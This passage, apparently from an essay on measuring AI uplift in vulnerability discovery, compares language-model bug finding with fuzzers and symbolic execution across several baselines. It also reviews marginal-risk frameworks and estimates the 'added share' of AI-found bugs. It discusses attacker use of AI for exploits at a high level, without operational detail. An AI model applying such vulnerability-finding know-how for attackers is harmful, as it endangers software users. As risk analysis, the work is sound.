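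- The achievable baseline is what those tools could find with more harnesses, oracles and computing time.
- The attacker's baseline is what a particular attacker would realistically have found without the model, with tools or by hand.

The OpenSSL bug is AI-added against the deployed baseline, because years of fuzzing had missed it, but not against the achievable baseline, because an ordinary fuzzer found it as soon as it had a suitable harness. An attacker probably wouldn't have written that harness, since no relevant protocol known to OpenSSL's developers could trigger the bug. The bug is therefore probably AI-added against the attacker's baseline, but it would have been of little use to an attacker.

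The table gives similar judgements for three other bugs.

| Bug | Deployed | Achievable | Attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite's `generate_series` bug | Added | Probably not added | Depends on whether the attacker would build a fuzzer for SQL |
| FFmpeg's slice bug | Added | Uncertain | Probably added |
| A missing ownership check | Added | Not added, once somebody states the rule | Often not added, because people can find such flaws by hand |

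The achievable baseline is meaningful only with limits, because a fuzzer can find almost any bug given enough hints, such as the suggestion to shrink FFmpeg's slice table to 8 bits. A fair version might give an expert one week and a fixed amount of computing time, without revealing where the bug is.

### How far a better set-up can take an old tool

Symbolic execution gives some idea of how far the achievable baseline can move. In *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026) tested CrossHair, a symbolic executor for Python, on 11 web applications with about 1.16 million lines of code. CrossHair needs a contract for each function, which states what must be true before and after the function runs, and a model of any outside system the function uses, such as a database. People have usually had to write both by hand, so hardly anyone has used such tools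 on large web applications.

Suppose a function looks up an order and subtracts the discount from the subtotal. Its contract says that the balance must not be negative. CrossHair can't follow the lookup into a real database, so it needs a stand-in that returns an order:

- If the stand-in always returns a subtotal of 100 and a discount of 10, CrossHair checks only that case.
- If it returns any numbers at all, CrossHair will report impossible orders, such as one with a negative subtotal.
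- If it returns unknown numbers that obey the database's own rules, the solver can look for a realistic order whose discount exceeds its subtotal.

Granberry and colleagues had a coding agent read each application's database rules, build stand-ins of the last kind, and write the contracts. CrossHair could then run 81% of the 5,406 functions with contracts, up from 4.5% without this help. Many of CrossHair's initial reports were false alarms, so another agent reviewed them and wrote tests to confirm the real bugs on the unmodified applications.

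CrossHair found 221 confirmed bugs this way, and 110 of them were in functions it could run only with the agent's stand-ins. Most were crashes on unusual but permitted inputs, such as empty strings. The same model found 1,824 bugs when it just read the code, but it missed about a third of the bugs CrossHair found.

Better preparation made the old tool far more useful but did not bring it close to the model's total. The result is only a rough guide to the achievable baseline, because a language model did the preparation. Human experts might have written better contracts, but few projects would probably pay them to write more than 5,000.

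### What attackers would have done anyway

An attacker needs only one suitable bug, and it may not have to be new. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reports that the rise in exploitation in 2026 came mainly from flaws developers had already disclosed and patched. Google's researchers thought attackers might find it easier to have AI analyse patches than to look for unknown bugs. Fuzzers and a model's skill at finding new bugs are the wrong comparisons for that kind of attack.

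Some groups do use AI on unknown flaws. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) describes a criminal group's exploit for a web-based administration tool. The tool's developer had hardcoded a trust assumption that contradicted its login rules, so someone with a valid password could bypass two-factor authentication. An ordinary sanitizer wouldn't report this kind of flaw. However, Google's researchers inferred AI's involvement from the structure of the exploit, so the case is weaker evidence that AI also found the flaw.

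State groups and criminals start with different resources. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) mentions North Korean and Chinese groups that are experimenting with AI to exploit vulnerabilities. A well-funded state team can already write specialised fuzzers, so it may find almost as much without AI as conventional tools allow. The same model could add much more for a criminal who has never written a fuzzing harness.

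### How risk frameworks handle the comparison

Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess marginal risk, the additional risk that a technology creates. They were concerned with open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat and the likely attackers.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
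3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

In "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", Kapoor et al. used automated vulnerability detection as one of two worked examples. They counted fuzzers as part of the existing risk, which they noted depends heavily on an attacker's resources. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with open models, and judged the marginal risk low.

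Models have improved so much since 2024 that this judgement needs redoing, but the method still works. It also allows several baselines, including hypothetical ones. For example, one can compare an open model with a closed model whose developer monitors its use. Kapoor and colleagues warned that monitoring might not help much here, because a defender and an attacker may ask for the same search.

Their low estimate assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The history of fuzzing lends some support to this assumption. Carlini and colleagues recall that people worried fuzzers would help attackers, and that fuzzers did help them but later became an important defence. They expect language models to follow the same course eventually, but think attackers could have the advantage in the short term.

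AI developers' rules sometimes include a comparison with existing tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a threshold for a model that gives a moderately skilled attacker "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" in discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation. Fuzzers are publicly available, so finding a bug that the attacker could have found with AFL++ shouldn't count as uplift.

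A controlled trial can measure uplift by giving one group the model and comparing it with a group that doesn't have it. To measure what the model adds to fuzzing, both groups would need fuzzers and enough time to set them up. If the group without the model had only a web browser, the result would combine the model's contribution with that of any fuzzer the model ran.

Because the threshold is worded in terms of publicly available tools, a capable open model becomes part of the baseline once somebody releases it, and the next model has to beat it. Each new model could then add only a little to the last, even if AI as a whole added a great deal.

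*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) avoids this problem by starting from attackers who use little or no AI. It separates three kinds of uplift: a higher chance that an attack succeeds, more attacks, and the ability to reach better-defended victims. In the related *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts translate evidence such as benchmark scores into estimates of uplift, and a simulation combines them. The estimates could be misleading if the benchmark contains only bugs that fuzzers had already found.

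Other tests have no such baseline because they measure something different. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) distinguishes uplift, where the model helps a person, from autonomy, where it carries out a whole attack. Its autonomy test places models in 32 simulated environments. Success there can show that a model is dangerous by itself, even if an old scanner would have found every flaw the model used.

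### Calculating the added share

The added share puts a number on the comparison:

added share = AI-found bugs that the baseline would miss ÷ all AI-found bugs

For V8, the inputs are Big Sleep's 45 actionable vulnerabilities, Fuzzilli's 37 and the 25% overlap that Groß reports. The calculation here reads the overlap as a share of the union, meaning all the distinct bugs that either system found. If s is the number of shared bugs and o is the overlap, then:

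o = s ÷ (45 + 37 − s), so s = 82 × o ÷ (1 + o)

If the overlap is 25%, the two tools share about 16 bugs and Big Sleep found 29 that Fuzzilli didn't, for an added share of 64%. If the overlap is 60%, they share about 31 bugs and the added share is 31%. The second result is only illustrative, because the 60% comes from experiments on another set of bugs.

The 64% doesn't depend heavily on how one reads the overlap. If Groß meant a quarter of Big Sleep's 45 bugs, the added share would be 75%. Alternatively, the 82 bugs may all be distinct because developers had closed the duplicates. About 20 would then be shared, and if each system reported half of them first, the added share would be about 63%.

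The choice of baseline matters more. The 25% is what Fuzzilli found in production, the deployed baseline, while the 60% is what it could find in dedicated tests, which is closer to the achievable baseline. Using the 60% instead of the 25% roughly halves Big Sleep's apparent contribution.

The same calculation works for some of the other cases:

| AI-found bugs | Baseline | Missed by the baseline | Added share |
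|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzAgent's 102 | OSS-Fuzz's harnesses in the same experiment | 102 | 100% |
| 1,824 in Python web applications | CrossHair with AI-written contracts and stand-ins | About 1,680 | 92% |
| Big Sleep's 45 in V8 | Fuzzilli in production | About 29 | 64% |
| 54 in DARPA's final | Ordinary fuzzers on the right harnesses | 22 | 41% |
| Big Sleep's 45 in V8 (illustrative) | Fuzzilli in dedicated tests | About 14 | 31% |

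FuzzAgent's 100% is less impressive than it looks, because developers have already fixed most of what OSS-Fuzz's fuzzers can find in code they have tested for years, and a bug that OSS-Fuzz has already reported doesn't count as new. The added share against the deployed baseline will therefore be close to 100% for almost any new find in old code, however it is found. The added share is more informative for new code, where both methods start at about the same time, as on V8.

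The added share also leaves out the bugs that only the baseline found. Big Sleep found 16 of Fuzzilli's 37 bugs and missed the other 21, so a project that replaced its fuzzer with the agent would have lost more than half of the bugs the fuzzer found.

### Severity, cost, speed and skill

Counting bugs gives a harmless crash the same weight as a remote takeover. *Agentic Fuzzing*, for instance, reports 37 distinct bugs in V8, but only two received CVE numbers.

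Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) offers a broader comparison of severity. According to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, half of the vulnerabilities that Google considered likely AI finds let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other CVEs. Google also gave its own risk ratings to vulnerabilities from January to August 2026:

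| Google's risk rating | Likely found by AI | Not attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder | 3% | 3% |

The AI finds were more serious on average because more of them were rated medium instead of low. The share rated neither low nor medium, which should contain the most serious flaws, was about the same in both groups.

These figures don't show that models are better than fuzzers at finding serious bugs. Google thinks much of the difference comes from researchers pointing agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning widely. It also says public data undercounts AI finds, so AI probably found some of the "other" CVEs. And the comparison is with all other CVEs, not just those found by fuzzers, while most bugs that fuzzers find never get a CVE number.

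Even when two methods find about the same number of bugs, as Big Sleep and Fuzzilli did, the labor and computing they require can change which one is more practical. A useful comparison would count computing, failed runs and the time people spend checking reports. It would also separate the work of building a harness from the much smaller amount of work needed to reuse it later.

Speed matters because attackers act quickly once a flaw is public. An AI agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. They didn't have to find the bug themselves, so a flaw found by a defender's model can still help attackers if customers are slow to install the patch.

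This seems to be common, based on Mascellino's figures. The number of exploited vulnerabilities rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026, while zero-days, flaws that attackers use before the developer knows about them, rose from eight to 11, so known flaws account for about 60% of the increase. AI may have contributed by helping attackers study patches, but Google has no direct measure of how much.

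The user's skill may be the most important omission for estimates of risk. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find remote takeover vulnerabilities overnight and had a working exploit by morning. An expert might have found the same bugs with a fuzzer, which would make the added share against the achievable baseline zero. But the uplift for those engineers was still large, because they probably wouldn't have found or exploited the bugs without the model.

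### One shared finding in 121

Different models also find different issues. In Echo's test, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 had only one of 121 potential issues in common. Those 121 remained from 446 initial findings in two Java libraries and one JavaScript package, according to Mitchell.

Echo is a security vendor, so it has a commercial interest in showing that one scan isn't enough. It hasn't named the projects because their developers are still dealing with the reports, so outsiders can't yet check the findings. The models had rated 45% of the issues high or critical, but only 26% kept such a rating after Echo tested them.

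Many more issues probably remain if the result is roughly right. If each model independently has the same chance p of finding any given issue, the ratio of issues found by exactly one model to those found by exactly two should be (1 − p) ÷ p. Echo's ratio was 100 to 20, so p is one in six. This implies about 288 issues in total, of which all three models missed about 167. It also implies that all three would find one or two of the same issues, which is close to the actual result.

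The estimate is very rough. If some issues are easier for every model to find, the true total is higher than estimated, because the models tend to find the same easy ones and miss the hard ones. The total is lower if each model specialises in different kinds of flaw. False alarms that passed Echo's checks would also inflate the estimate, since they are probably less likely to appear in two models' results.

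The models' results overlapped much more when they had less code to search. On Sheng and colleagues' FuzzingBrain-Bench, at least one of three Claude models triggered a crash in 64 challenges, and all three did so in 33 of them. Those models came from the same company, a harness directed each one to particular code, and any valid crash counted. Echo's models could choose from a much larger set of possible flaws.

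Because the overlap is low, a defender who relies on one model will miss much of what another model could find. Under the simple assumptions above, even if the defender fixed everything that one model found, an attacker using a different model could still find five-sixths of what it would have found otherwise. The attacker's model wouldn't necessarily be expensive to run. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, cost about $22 to run in Echo's test, compared with $303 for Mythos, and it found valid issues that Mythos missed. However, Echo considered GLM-5.3 the least reliable of the three models at judging which flaws an attacker could exploit.

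A similar estimate is possible for V8. If Big Sleep and Fuzzilli found bugs independently and shared 16, the total would be about 45 × 37 ÷ 16, or 104. Together they found 66, so 38 would remain undiscovered. If they shared 31 bugs instead, the total would be only 54, and about three would remain. Quick fixes may have lowered the overlap without leaving more bugs in V8, in which case the larger estimate is probably too high.
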